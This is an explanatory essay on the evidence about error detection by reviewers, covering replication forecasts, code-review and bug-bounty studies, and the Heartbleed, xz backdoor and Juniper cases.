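One way to collect forecasts is a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks replication is 70% likely should buy at any price below 70 cents, so the final price works as the group's estimate of the probability. *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber et al., 2015) reports on such markets among psychologists. Counting any price above 50 cents as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 71%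 of 41 findings. A survey of the same people before trading was right about 58%.

Later projects gave mixed evidence on how well experts are calibrated. Camerer and colleagues (2016) successfully replicated 11 of 18 economics experiments (61%), compared with a market forecast of 75%. Camerer and colleagues (2018) successfully replicated 62% of 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*, compared with an average market forecast of 63%.

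Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, combined four such projects with 103 findings, about half of which had replicated. The markets were right 73% of the time. Trading mattered less than Dreber's result had suggested, because the average survey answer correlated with the outcomes almost as strongly as the market price did (0.56 against 0.58). The strength of the original statistical evidence also helped predict whether a finding would replicate, so the papers themselves contained part of what the experts knew.

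People without expertise can use information about the strength of the evidence too. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, gave 233 people without a doctorate in psychology plain descriptions of 27 studies and asked them to forecast which would replicate. Their forecasts were right 59% of the time, and 67% when the descriptions included the strength of the original evidence.

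The American defence research agency DARPA took the idea further in its SCORE programme, which aimed to rate the credibility of thousands of social science claims without repeating every study. One of its teams had small groups estimate the chance of replication privately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Fraser and colleagues (2023) reported that this method was right 84% of the time in a test on 25 claims. It did less well in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to early papers about the pandemic and then replicated 29 of the claims. Groups of experienced participants classified 61% correctly and groups of beginners 69%. With so few claims, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that experience helped.

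| Forecasters | Findings | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists, survey (Dreber and colleagues) | 41 | 58% |
| Psychologists, market (Dreber and colleagues) | 41 | 71% |
| Researchers, four markets combined (Gordon and colleagues) | 103 | 73% |
| Lay people, description only (Hoogeveen and colleagues) | 27 | 59% |
| Lay people, also told the strength of the evidence | 27 | 67% |
| Experienced groups, pandemic research (Marcoci and colleagues) | 29 | 61% |
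| Beginner groups, pandemic research | 29 | 69% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the sets of findings differ and the lay figures are for individual forecasts, while the others pool many people's opinions. Averaging would probably have improved the lay forecasts too. Even so, the gap between experts and others is smaller than you might expect for work in the experts' own field. Chance explains some of the shortfall from 100%, because a finding can fail to replicate through bad luck in either experiment, with no error for anyone to detect.

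AI systems can also forecast replication. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020) trained a model on the text of published studies and found that it predicted replication about as well as prediction markets did. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed language models and 171 neuroscientists two versions of an abstract, one with altered results, and asked which was real. The models chose correctly 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. Those models are now several generations old. This task doesn't test whether they can judge if a study would replicate, because the genuine abstract may describe a false finding.

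### Data, time and motive

Defenders of peer review can reply that these experiments were not a fair test, because the reviewers lacked the data and had little time, and nothing depended on the result.

The errors described above were detectable from the material provided, so missing data can't explain why they were missed. The *BMJ*'s planted errors were in the papers, the stem-cell trial's contradictions were printed in its tables, and the code that participants saw was enough to reveal each vulnerability. None of these studies tested how reviewers would do with fuller access. A reviewer with the patient records, for example, might find invented patients that no reader of the paper could detect.

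Spending more time on a paper probably helps reviewers somewhat. In the stem-cell experiment, the correlation between time spent and errors found was only 0.22. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent about two hours per paper, according to figures in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, and still missed most of the major errors. They might have done much better with a week, but journals seldom get that much of a referee's time.

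The point about motive is the strongest of the three. Schroter and colleagues accept that reviewers may make less effort on an artificial task, but add that those who know they are being watched may try harder. Some of the *BMJ*'s reviewers discovered that the papers came from published articles. A few of them assumed the work must be good, and others guessed what was going on and searched harder. In the stem-cell experiment, only 30% of readers said they had looked for discrepancies in both main tables, although the researchers had asked them to. Many had instead read as they normally would, comparing the treatment groups or thinking about the conclusions.

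But real reviewers may be weakly motivated too. Most referees work unpaid, and a casual reader of a published paper has even less reason to check its arithmetic. Editors may not want referees to check it, either. Del Mar and Hoffmann describe a survey in which reviewers ranked assessing the risk of bias, and checking that the conclusions matched the results, among their most important tasks. Editors ranked these tasks much lower and mainly wanted to know whether the reviewer recommended publication and whether the topic was important. A reviewer who reports few errors may therefore have done what the editor wanted. This is still a problem for anyone who takes "peer-reviewed" to mean that someone searched for errors.

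### Number, skill and instructions

Adding readers helps, provided somebody collects what they find. Cole, Nowbar and colleagues (2015), in *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, had three scientists independently read 100 trial reports, half of which journals had retracted. After pooling their lists and checking each item with a fourth, senior scientist, they had 479 discrepancies. Of these, 62% were spotted by only one of the three readers and just 14% by all three. The senior scientist added 33 that all three had missed.

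These counts also allow a rough estimate of what nobody found. Ecologists face the same problem when they trap animals. If they catch most of the animals only once, there are probably many more that they never caught. A standard formula by the statistician Anne Chao puts the number missed by three readers at no less than about

(2/3) × f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₁ is the number of discrepancies that exactly one reader found and f₂ the number that exactly two found. With f₁ = 299 and f₂ = 78, the answer is about 380. In that case the three scientists together found a little over half of the discrepancies, and each of them found about 27%, close to the rate in the *BMJ* trial. The estimate would be too high if each scientist had tended to look for a different kind of mistake. Still, it suggests that a fourth and fifth reader would have been well worth having.

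Almost as soon as the paper appeared, an academic reader found three mistakes in it, as Times Higher Education's *Mistakes found in paper that identified retraction-error link* (2015) reports. The reader wondered whether the team had put them there as a test, but it had not.

Editors can add reviewers more easily than they can find skilled ones, mainly because skill is hard to recognise. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews they had written over four years. Academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict better reviews. The few characteristics that did, such as being relatively early in one's career, were weak predictors. Reviewers may still differ in skill, but a CV is a poor guide to which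 ones are good. However, the editors rated the reviews' general quality, and a courteous, well-organised review can miss a fatal error.

Short training doesn't solve this. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, although the results varied widely and many participants dropped out. Cochrane, which publishes summaries of medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Longer training might do more. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research that linked extended study of epidemiology and statistics with better reviewing, though this seems to conflict with Callaham and Tercier's result.

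Instructions look more promising, at least when they give reviewers a narrow task. In *Discrepancy review*, pairs of reviewers compared a paper with the plan its authors had registered in advance. They mostly agreed about substantial departures from the plan and less about minor ones. Early-career researchers who trained with a tool for checking how trials are reported were better at spotting inadequate reporting than journals' usual reviewers. But Cochrane found that merely emailing reviewers to ask them to check items on a checklist probably made little or no difference to how completely papers reported their methods.

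Reviewers told to look for specific problems, such as security flaws or departures from a registered plan, may pay less attention to everything else. An editor with several reviewers could reduce this risk by giving each a different task.

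## What the records of software projects and bug bounties show

Experiments with planted errors measure how well people check work when researchers ask them to. The records of software projects can show how well people check it in their ordinary work, because they include who changed each file, who reviewed the change and which flaws turned up later. But nobody assigns reviewers to files at random, so files with many reviewers may differ from the rest in other ways.

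### Files that many people changed

The best-known test of Linus's law on such records seems to contradict the law. Meneely and Williams (2009) found that files changed by nine or more developers were sixteen times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer (recounted in Millar 2022, *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software*).

Meneely's *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* reports that in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, 44.4% of the files changed by nine or more developers were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the rest. Only about 60 of the more than 10,000 files had been changed by that many developers, and these accounted for 9.5% of the vulnerable files. Vulnerable files also had more developers on average in the PHP programming language and in Wireshark, a network analysis program with only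 19 developers.

But Meneely counted the people who had changed a file, not those who had read it. Raymond claimed that a crowd would find bugs, whereas people who edit a file can also add them. The vulnerable kernel files had been changed 14.2 times on average and the others 4.0 times, so programmers had more than three times as many chances to make a mistake in the vulnerable files. Meneely's own explanation is "too many cooks in the kitchen". Developers of the vulnerable files also tended to work on many other files at the same time.

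In a separate study with the network equipment company Cisco, Meneely and colleagues found that larger teams and steady growth were associated with better software in later months, and accelerating growth with worse software, so size alone may not be the problem. Brooks's law would predict roughly this pattern, since newcomers need help from people who already know the code.

### Files that many people reviewed

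In *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (2014), Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues analysed 159,254 code reviews from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 667 vulnerabilities found after its release. Files that more people had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had worked on earlier reviews of security fixes.

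This looks like a good argument for a few experts over many ordinary reviewers, but complex and important files attract both reviewers and flaws. Code that handles passwords is easy to get wrong, and a sensible project will ask more people to check it. Statisticians call this kind of shared cause a confounder. In the following invented example, having many reviewers halves the risk for simple files and also for complex ones:

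| Vulnerable files | Few reviewers | Many reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple files | 16 of 800 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Complex files | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All files | 20 of 820 (2.4%) | 9 of 180 (5%) |

In the bottom row alone, extra reviewers appear to double the risk. Meneely and colleagues removed part of this problem by adjusting for file size, but a short file can still be difficult or important.

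The records also contain only the vulnerabilities that somebody has found, so Meneely's dissertation calls the remaining files "neutral" rather than safe. A file counts as vulnerable if many people study it and find its flaws, but an equally flawed file that nobody reads counts as neutral. Linus's law, if true, could therefore produce some of the pattern that seems to refute it.

The studies also differ in their findings. *Linus's Law*, by Favato, Ishitani and colleagues, examined projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, starting with seven popular ones written in Java. Its subtitle is "More Eyes Fewer Flaws".

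### Comparisons that deal with some of the confounding

One way to reduce the problem is to look only at changes that contained a flaw and ask whether the reviewers caught it. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) did this for Chromium OS, an operating system related to the browser, by comparing 516 reviews that caught a security flaw with 374 that missed one. The number of reviewers made no significant difference to whether a flaw was caught.

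That is better evidence against simply adding reviewers, although projects may still assign more people to changes whose flaws are harder to see. Reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when a change affected many directories, and less likely when the review took longer. Those who had done more reviews missed more, possibly because the most active reviewers are also the most overworked. This need not contradict the Chromium result, because general reviewing experience is different from experience with security fixes.

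How often reviewers caught a flaw depended heavily on its type. In the sample, they had caught 109 of 122 synchronisation errors, which arise when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other, but had missed 72 of 81 failures to check input properly, the category that includes the negative holiday days in the experiment by Braz and colleagues. Paul and colleagues concluded that reviewers do well when a few lines of code reveal the flaw, and badly when they would have to run the program or understand a large part of it.

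The researchers collected the caught and missed flaws separately, so these fractions aren't detection probabilities. They found the caught ones by searching review comments for 105 keywords. These included "race" and "deadlock", which are names for synchronisation errors, so such errors were easier to find in the comments than flaws with no standard name.

Other researchers have studied review coverage, the share of changes that at least one person reviewed. This tests whether some review is better than none, which is easier to show than whether a fifth reviewer adds anything to four. *A Security Perspective on Code Review* reports that earlier research had linked higher coverage to fewer bugs after release. In *Code review regression analysis of open source GitHub projects*, Christopher Thompson and David Wagner looked for such links across a large sample of projects. They used a statistical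 model to estimate how many of each project's reported issues were security bugs. Their results supported the earlier work on code review, security and quality.

Thompson then studied projects that had introduced code review partway through their development, in a dissertation titled *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*. Comparing a project with its own past controls for whatever stays constant about it, such as its purpose. Introducing review seemed to reduce security issues in projects that already had many of them, but to increase the total number of issues people reported.

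Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing cause and effect, but a project with an unusually bad run of security problems will probably have fewer later, whatever it does. Projects may also introduce review because they are growing, and growth brings more users to report issues. To find out whether review is the cause, a project would have to assign extra reviewers to some changes at random and then search all the changes equally hard for flaws.

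### What bounty hunters find

Bug bounties test something closer to Raymond's crowd, because outsiders decide for themselves what to examine. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs bounties for other organisations. They found that the number of bugs B in a programme grew with the number of researchers h roughly as

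B ∝ h^1.10

with an uncertainty of about 0.03 in the exponent. Doubling the number of researchers therefore went with 2.14 times as many bugs, and ten times as many researchers went with 12.6 times as many. If everyone were searching the same small stock of bugs, newcomers would increasingly repeat what others had found, and the exponent would be below 1.

This supports Linus's law less than it seems to. The comparison is between programmes, and a company with a large, complicated and famous product will attract more researchers and also have more bugs to find. The count also apparently leaves out people who searched and found nothing, as bounty records usually do. If everyone counted found at least one bug, the total number of bugs can hardly grow much more slowly than the number of people.

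Within a single programme, each researcher found a limited number of bugs. The share of researchers who found more than x bugs fell roughly as 1/x^1.63, so of every hundred who passed some high number, only about two passed ten times that number. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for an older theory by Brady and colleagues, in which each tester has particular skills and habits, finds the bugs these reveal and then has trouble finding more. The theory is close to Raymond's argument that contributors help because they have different tools.

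The payments encourage researchers to move between programmes. For a researcher working on a single programme, the frequency of finding a kth bug fell as k^−1.85, while the total reward for k bugs grew as k^1.40. The product of the two is the expected payoff, which falls as k^−0.45, so it is about a third as large for the tenth bug as for the first. Across all programmes, the same calculation gives a payoff that rises slowly, as k^0.19. A researcher therefore does better by trying many programmes than by studying one in depth, and permanent staff may be left to find the flaws that take months of study. Maillart and colleagues recommend that programmes put effort into recruiting new people rather than keeping those who have already done well.

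Discoveries also slowed down with time. The rate after a programme's launch fell roughly as

1/t^0.40

where t is the time since launch. By week 10 a typical programme was getting 40% as many valid reports as in week 1, and by week 100 it was getting 16%. This is a slow decline. Adding up the reports gives a total that grows as t^0.6, so a programme with 100 valid reports in its first year could expect about 52 more in its second. The total never levels off, at least on this formula. Individual programmes varied, and Twitter's rate stayed almost constant.

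Reports to a bug bounty programme decline partly because researchers leave for newer programmes, where the easy bugs are still available. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to each existing programme. A decline in reports may therefore mean that a company's software has become safer, or that people have stopped looking for bugs in it.

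### Insiders and outsiders

A company considering a bounty will want to know whether outsiders find anything that its own staff would miss. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, compared outsiders with staff in Chromium and Firefox, whose code is open and whose developers pay for reports. In their data, a rediscovery is a report of a flaw that someone else had already reported. Stable releases are the versions that ordinary people use, and development releases are unfinished versions, mostly for testers.

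| | Chromium, 2008–2022 | Firefox, 2012–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports from insiders | 13,137 | 4,229 |
| Valid reports from outsiders | 12,221 | 1,837 |
| Flaws rediscovered, stable releases | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Flaws rediscovered, development releases | 4.3% | 12.4% |

Outsiders sent in 48% of the reports for Chromium and 30% for Firefox, and their findings differed from those of insiders. In Chromium, insiders most often reported code that reads or writes outside the memory allotted to it, while outsiders most often reported code that keeps using memory after the program has released it. In Firefox, both groups reported the first kind of flaw most often, but insiders found the most flaws in the part that speeds up JavaScript, and outsiders in the part that represents the structure of web pages. The flaws reported by the two groups also differed significantly in severity and in which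 releases they affected. Of the outsiders' Chromium reports, 79% concerned stable releases, compared with 50% of the insiders'.

This is good evidence that outsiders complement a company's staff. It doesn't show which group is more efficient, because nobody recorded the hours either group spent, and the insiders' reports include flaws found by the companies' automated tools. The figures also don't cover unpaid volunteers who read code.

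More reports don't necessarily mean more protection, since fixing a flaw helps users only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited. In Firefox, the component with the most exploited flaws seldom appeared in outsiders' reports. With so few cases, this may be chance, but paying for the number and severity of flaws could be steering people away from the flaws attackers use.

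### What a low rediscovery rate implies

A low rediscovery rate suggests that many flaws are still hidden, as the small overlap between the three scientists' lists of discrepancies suggested for the trial reports. Suppose two teams search the same program independently, and nobody fixes anything until both have finished. Each finds 100 flaws, and 9 of them are the same, so the first team found 9% of the second team's flaws. If it also found about 9% of all the flaws in the program, there are about 1,100 in total, and more than 900 are still hidden. If the teams had shared 50 flaws instead, the same reasoning would give a total of 200, with 50 still hidden.

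This calculation does not apply directly to the browsers. Developers fix flaws after the first report, in 81 days on average for stable Chromium releases, and researchers can't then rediscover them in the current version. Programmes also seldom pay for duplicate reports, so researchers have a reason to avoid places where others are looking. Both effects lower the rediscovery rate and make the number of undiscovered flaws look larger than it is. The number can also look too small, because some flaws are easier to find than others. If both teams find mostly the easy ones, their findings will overlap a lot and they may conclude that they have found nearly everything.

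Some flaws do seem harder to find than others. Rediscoveries were most common in the first few days after the original report, then became rare but continued for a long time. Atefi and colleagues concluded that people find a limited pool of flaws quickly, and that others may stay hidden for long periods. A rediscovery rate of around 9% is therefore consistent with a large number of undiscovered flaws, but it isn't enough to determine how many there are.

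### How long flaws survive in open code

Flaws in open-source code can survive for years, longer than you might expect if many people were examining it. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected 5,914 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects and estimated the time from the change that introduced each flaw to the change that fixed it. The average was 1,501 days, or just over four years. It was about two years in Chromium, nearly five in Linux and seven in OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained Heartbleed.

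The researchers estimated when a flaw had entered the code by averaging the dates when programmers had last changed the lines its fix affected. On 1,171 vulnerabilities with a known origin, this method overestimated the average lifetime by only 117 days. Single estimates were often wrong by years, so only the averages are reliable. A flaw also cannot be older than the code that contains it, so projects that often rewrite their code tend to have younger flaws, and differences between projects don't simply reflect how many people were reading.

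The vulnerabilities' lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution. Half were fixed within about 1,041 days, and in any given year developers fixed about 22% of those that remained. A flaw that has survived for five years is therefore no more likely to be fixed in the next year than a new one. This seems to conflict with Atefi and colleagues' pool of quick-to-find flaws, but developers often fix the easiest flaws before release, and those seldom enter the public catalogue.

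These figures cover only flaws that somebody eventually found. A vulnerability that has gone unnoticed for 20 years has no recorded lifetime, so the true average may be much longer. The study also doesn't include closed programs, because outsiders cannot see their histories. Four years is a long time for a flaw to survive in public, but without that comparison it doesn't show that open code is worse than closed code.

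Other measurements also show that many flaws last for years. Help Net Security's *Open source vulnerabilities go undetected for over four years* takes its figure from GitHub's own analysis of more than 45,000 projects. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports a lower figure, with half of the vulnerabilities staying in the code for more than a year.

Vulnerabilities' lifetimes aren't clearly getting shorter, either. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of vulnerabilities when they were fixed rose by about 43 days per year. The researchers thought it more likely that developers were adding flaws about as fast as they were removing them than that they were clearing a backlog of old flaws and adding few new ones. Clearing a backlog should have changed the shape of the distribution of ages, which stayed the same. Still, vulnerable code was younger on average than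 code in general, and in some projects the gap was widening, which suggests that the oldest parts may be maturing. Shi, Zou and colleagues, however, found in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* that both the OpenBSD operating system and Firefox became less vulnerable over the years, although their developers weren't necessarily writing more secure code.

Automated tools now do some of the searching. Fuzzing tools, for example, feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash. Alexopoulos and colleagues saw no drop in the lifetimes of Linux vulnerabilities after modern fuzzing tools arrived, though the tools had found thousands of bugs. Most of those bugs never entered the public catalogue.

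Finding bugs is no longer the main difficulty for the Linux kernel. Bai, She and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied 6,946 fixed bugs that Google's automatic fuzzing system had reported, and found that reports now arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them. Somebody has to work out the cause of each bug, write a repair and persuade the other developers to accept it, and even the fixed bugs often stayed open for weeks. Repairs that belonged in a different part of the kernel from the crash took a median of 55 days, compared with 33 for other bugs. At least 4.1% of the repairs corrected an earlier repair in the same collection.

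## Heartbleed, the xz backdoor and other flaws in open code

Heartbleed went unreported for about two years, a short time for an OpenSSL vulnerability. In data from Alexopoulos and colleagues, the project's vulnerabilities lasted seven years on average. People still argue about Heartbleed because the mistake was so simple and anyone could have read the code that contained it.

### How Heartbleed worked

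OpenSSL is a free library of encryption code that other programs use to protect internet connections, such as the one between your browser and your bank. Computers may drop a connection that has been silent for too long, so one can send a "heartbeat", a short message that keeps it open. The message contains arbitrary data, called the payload, and a number giving its length. The other computer is supposed to send the same payload back.

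*How the Heartbleed bug reveals a flaw in online security* (Merkel, 2014) gives the example of a heartbeat with the payload "12345" and a stated length of 5 characters. OpenSSL never checked the stated length against the message it had received, so an attacker could send "12345" with a stated length of 50,000 and get back those five characters followed by the next 49,995 in the computer's memory. The length field had two bytes, so its maximum value was 65,535, and each request could extract up to about 64 kilobytes.

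Attackers could repeat the request as often as they liked, and Codenomicon's *The Heartbleed Bug* reports that this left nothing unusual in a server's logs. The leaked memory might be useless, or it might contain passwords or the private key that a website uses to prove its identity. After the flaw became public, one researcher obtained a private key with 2.5 million requests and another with only 100,000, according to Communications of the ACM. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimated that 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites were initially vulnerable. A few lines of code fixed the flaw by making OpenSSL ignore any heartbeat that overstated its length.

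### From the mistake to the fix

Robin Seggelmann, a German doctoral student who had co-written the heartbeat standard, wrote the code in 2011. Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's four core developers, reviewed it, did not notice the missing check, and added the code to the project on 31 December. It reached users in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012. Seggelmann later called the error "a really simple mistake", as The Register (2014) reported.

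Neel Mehta of Google found Heartbleed on 21 March 2014. According to Wheeler's *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (2014), Mehta was reviewing the source code at the time. About twelve days later, engineers at the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it independently while improving a tool that tests programs by sending them unexpected messages. Business Insider's *How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug The Internet Has* describes how they saw private keys leaking from their own server.

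eWeek's *Will Open-Source Money Prevent the Next Heartbleed?* argues that people found the flaw partly because the code was open. That fits Mehta's discovery, but Codenomicon's method works from the outside and could have exposed the same flaw in a closed program.

For 17 days only a small group knew about Heartbleed. Google repaired its own servers on the day of the discovery but did not tell OpenSSL's developers until 1 April. Cloudflare and Akamai, which carry traffic for many websites, got private warnings. Cisco and the makers of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, learned of the flaw with everyone else on 7 April, when OpenSSL published the fix. Durumeric and colleagues looked for earlier attacks in traffic recorded at four sites and found none. After the announcement they saw attempts to exploit the flaw from almost 700 sources, the first within 24 hours. These findings support keeping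 a flaw secret until a fix is ready, though records from four sites could easily miss a few targeted attacks.

The last step is getting the correction to those who rely on the work. All but five of the 100 most popular websites were safe within a day, but among the top million, 3% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable almost two months later. Installing the fix did not protect sites against attackers who might already have copied their keys. Of the sites that were still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their security certificates in the following month, and 14% of those kept the old private key, so the new certificate did not make them any safer. Durumeric and colleagues then wrote to the operators of vulnerable servers, which increased patching by 47%.

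### Who was looking

*The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that OpenSSL had no full-time developers when Heartbleed came to light, while Steve Marquess, who handled the OpenSSL Software Foundation's money, counted one in a 2014 essay. A handful of people maintained code that much of the internet relied on, and the foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. Almost 1,500 reported issues were unanswered, so someone who reported a bug might have waited years for a reply.

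More money alone would not have produced more reviewers. Marquess had about $100,000 of signed consulting contracts, at $250 an hour, that nobody qualified was free to work on. With few exceptions, these contracts were for particular pieces of work and didn't cover reviewing existing code. Merkel puts most of the blame on the businesses that used OpenSSL. They could see how the project worked, and many could have afforded an audit.

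The code was open, but few qualified people were looking at it. Schneier, in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, writes that nobody took the time to review the code after its release. But Marquess pointed out that security researchers had been studying OpenSSL for years, and that any of them would have been proud to find this bug. Nobody counted the people who read the heartbeat code. Open review may have failed because nobody else read it, or because those who did missed the error.

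Probably both happened. Henson certainly read the code and missed the error. It was a failure to check input, a kind of error that Chromium OS's reviewers also often missed. To catch one, a reader has to notice that a line is missing. OpenSSL was also unusually hard to read. Wheeler recounts that two experts on software security at first misunderstood how it managed memory and later had to correct their paper.

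### Did Heartbleed refute Linus's law?

Many commentators thought the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL showed a failure of open scrutiny. CIO's *Why open source software isn't as secure as you think* (2014) took it as proof that code anyone can inspect may never be inspected. When a post on mathbabe's *does openssl bug prove that open source code doesnt work* (2014) claimed that the "many eyes" system had worked as intended, a commenter replied that this was like saying the Titanic's lifeboats had worked.

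These critics are right about the popular slogan, but Raymond was writing about people who trace failures they run into. Heartbleed caused no failures for them to trace, because ordinary heartbeat requests state the correct length and OpenSSL answered them correctly. Heartbleed is therefore weaker evidence against Raymond's original argument than against the slogan.

Marquess defended the law, telling Communications of the ACM that the important word is "enough", and that visible code doesn't help if nobody has the time or motivation to look at it. Seggelmann also wanted more reviewers. Datamation's *does heartbleed disprove open source is safer* raises the familiar objection that this defense is circular, but OpenSSL's tiny staff and backlog of reports are separate evidence that people could have pointed to before anyone found Heartbleed.

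In *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin argued that reviewers have to "really look" at code, and that their number is not what matters. He said they need to use automated tools that analyse the code and others that monitor it as it runs. They also need to know about security, which he said most programmers have never learned, and the project needs a careful design before anyone reviews it.

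The tools of the time would mostly have missed Heartbleed. Lippert (2014) admitted in *Heartbleed and static analysis* that Coverity, whose software analyses source code for errors, had no check for this kind of defect. The company soon added one. Fuzzing tools usually missed such flaws too, because reading too much memory seldom causes a crash. They work much better with an address checker, which stops a program as soon as it reads memory that it shouldn't. In 2015 Hanno Böck used this combination to find Heartbleed automatically in six hours. The address checker had been available since 2012, but the fuzzing tool was little known and harder to use in 2014.

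Wheeler's simplest suggestion needs no special tool. Programmers mostly test whether a program handles correct input properly, and he recommends also sending it input it should reject. A single test with a false length would have exposed Heartbleed immediately, if somebody had thought to write it. This fits Bellovin's view best. Someone is more likely to think of the right test in a larger crowd, but also in a small team that knows how attackers work.

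### What changed at OpenSSL

In the week after the announcement, about 200 people donated roughly $9,000. Larger sums came from the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which the Linux Foundation set up that month with money from technology companies. The initiative paid for two full-time developers and an audit, and other donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the project had grown from two main developers to fifteen members. From July 2014 a core team member had to approve every change, and from 2017 each change needed two approvals.

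By Walden's count, OpenSSL published an average of 4 vulnerabilities a year before 2014, and 7 a year in the last four years before Heartbleed. From 2014 to 2016 it published 91, about 30 a year. Only five of these were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86, presumably including Heartbleed itself, were in older code. From 2017 to 2019 the rate fell to about 7 a year, and the average severity was lower than before.

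This is better evidence for the "too few eyes" reading than anything about Heartbleed itself, because more people looked and they found dozens of old flaws. But the new reviewers included paid developers and auditors as well as volunteers, and they had better tools. Only 16 of OpenSSL's vulnerability reports include the technique used to find the flaw, and in all 16 it was fuzzing. These results fit Bellovin's position as well as they fit Raymond's.

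The formal audits of OpenSSL found relatively few serious flaws. According to Portside, Marquess said in 2014 that OpenSSL had never had a security audit. An audit in 2016 reported four potentially serious problems, two of which might have let an attacker run code, but only one published vulnerability is credited to the audit team. A second audit, published in 2019, found two flaws that attackers could have used to knock servers offline, and the developers fixed both before release. By 2016, though, two years of searching had already removed many of the flaws that were easier to find.

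The number of people writing changes to OpenSSL also grew, from 51 before Heartbleed to 554 in the following five and a half years. About 60% of the newcomers and remaining veterans contributed only once, so a small core still did much of the work. Reports fell after 2016, but the code still had flaws, and AI systems found more of them in 2025 and 2026.

### The xz backdoor

In 2024 an outsider found a backdoor in xz, a set of free tools for compressing files that most versions of Linux include. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that somebody has put there on purpose, and this one was much harder to find than a missing check.

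Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had maintained xz largely alone. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful changes, while other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and gained the right to publish releases. On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan released version 5.6.0, which contained code that would let the holder of a secret key run commands on certain Linux servers through SSH, the program that administrators use to log in remotely.

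Someone reading the public source code would have had little chance of spotting the xz backdoor. Jia Tan had disguised the harmful code as compressed test data, and the script that activated it was only in the release packages, not in the public repository. Hoepman and Jacobs had warned that published code can differ from the code that runs. Jia Tan was also the project's trusted insider, so review by that insider offered no protection.

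Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring the speed of a test version of Linux when he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He remembered a strange memory error from some weeks earlier, traced both problems to xz, and compared the release package with the public repository. On 29 March, five weeks after the first harmful release, he published his findings on a security mailing list. Other people quickly worked out more of what the code did. The backdoor had reached some test versions of Linux, but hardly any of the stable versions that most servers run.

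Freund did not work on xz and was not a security specialist. He had a symptom and the means to trace it to its cause, which is almost exactly the situation Raymond described. In *Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs*, the maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, reports a similar pattern for its 30 known vulnerabilities. People generally found them while investigating a problem they had run into, though the flaws had existed for 2,100 days on average. If xz had been closed software, Freund could still have noticed the delay, but finding the cause would have been much harder, and he might have had to leave it to the vendor.

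The discovery of the xz backdoor was also lucky. A more efficient backdoor might not have slowed logins enough for anyone to notice, and few people would spend days investigating a half-second delay. Openness also helped the attacker, because a stranger with no verified identity could join the project and earn trust by doing good work. A company that checks its employees' identities would be harder to infiltrate this way, but not impossible.

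### A closed-source comparison

In December 2015 the network equipment company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the closed-source operating system of some of its firewalls. One change could let an eavesdropper decrypt private connections. Another, in later versions, let anyone who knew a master password log in as an administrator. The first change had been there since 2012, more than three years earlier.

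Juniper's staff found the code in an internal review. Expert review succeeded, but late, since the company had been shipping the altered software to customers all that time. Within days of the announcement, outside researchers found the master password by examining the released software without its source code. They could do this quickly because Juniper had told them there was something to find.

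| | Heartbleed | xz backdoor | Juniper firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Open | Open | Closed |
| Origin | Mistake | Planted by a maintainer | Planted by an unknown party |
| From release to discovery | Two years | Five weeks | More than three years |
| Found by | A Google engineer, then Codenomicon | A programmer outside the project | The company's own staff |
| First clue | Code review, then an automated test | Slow logins | Code review |

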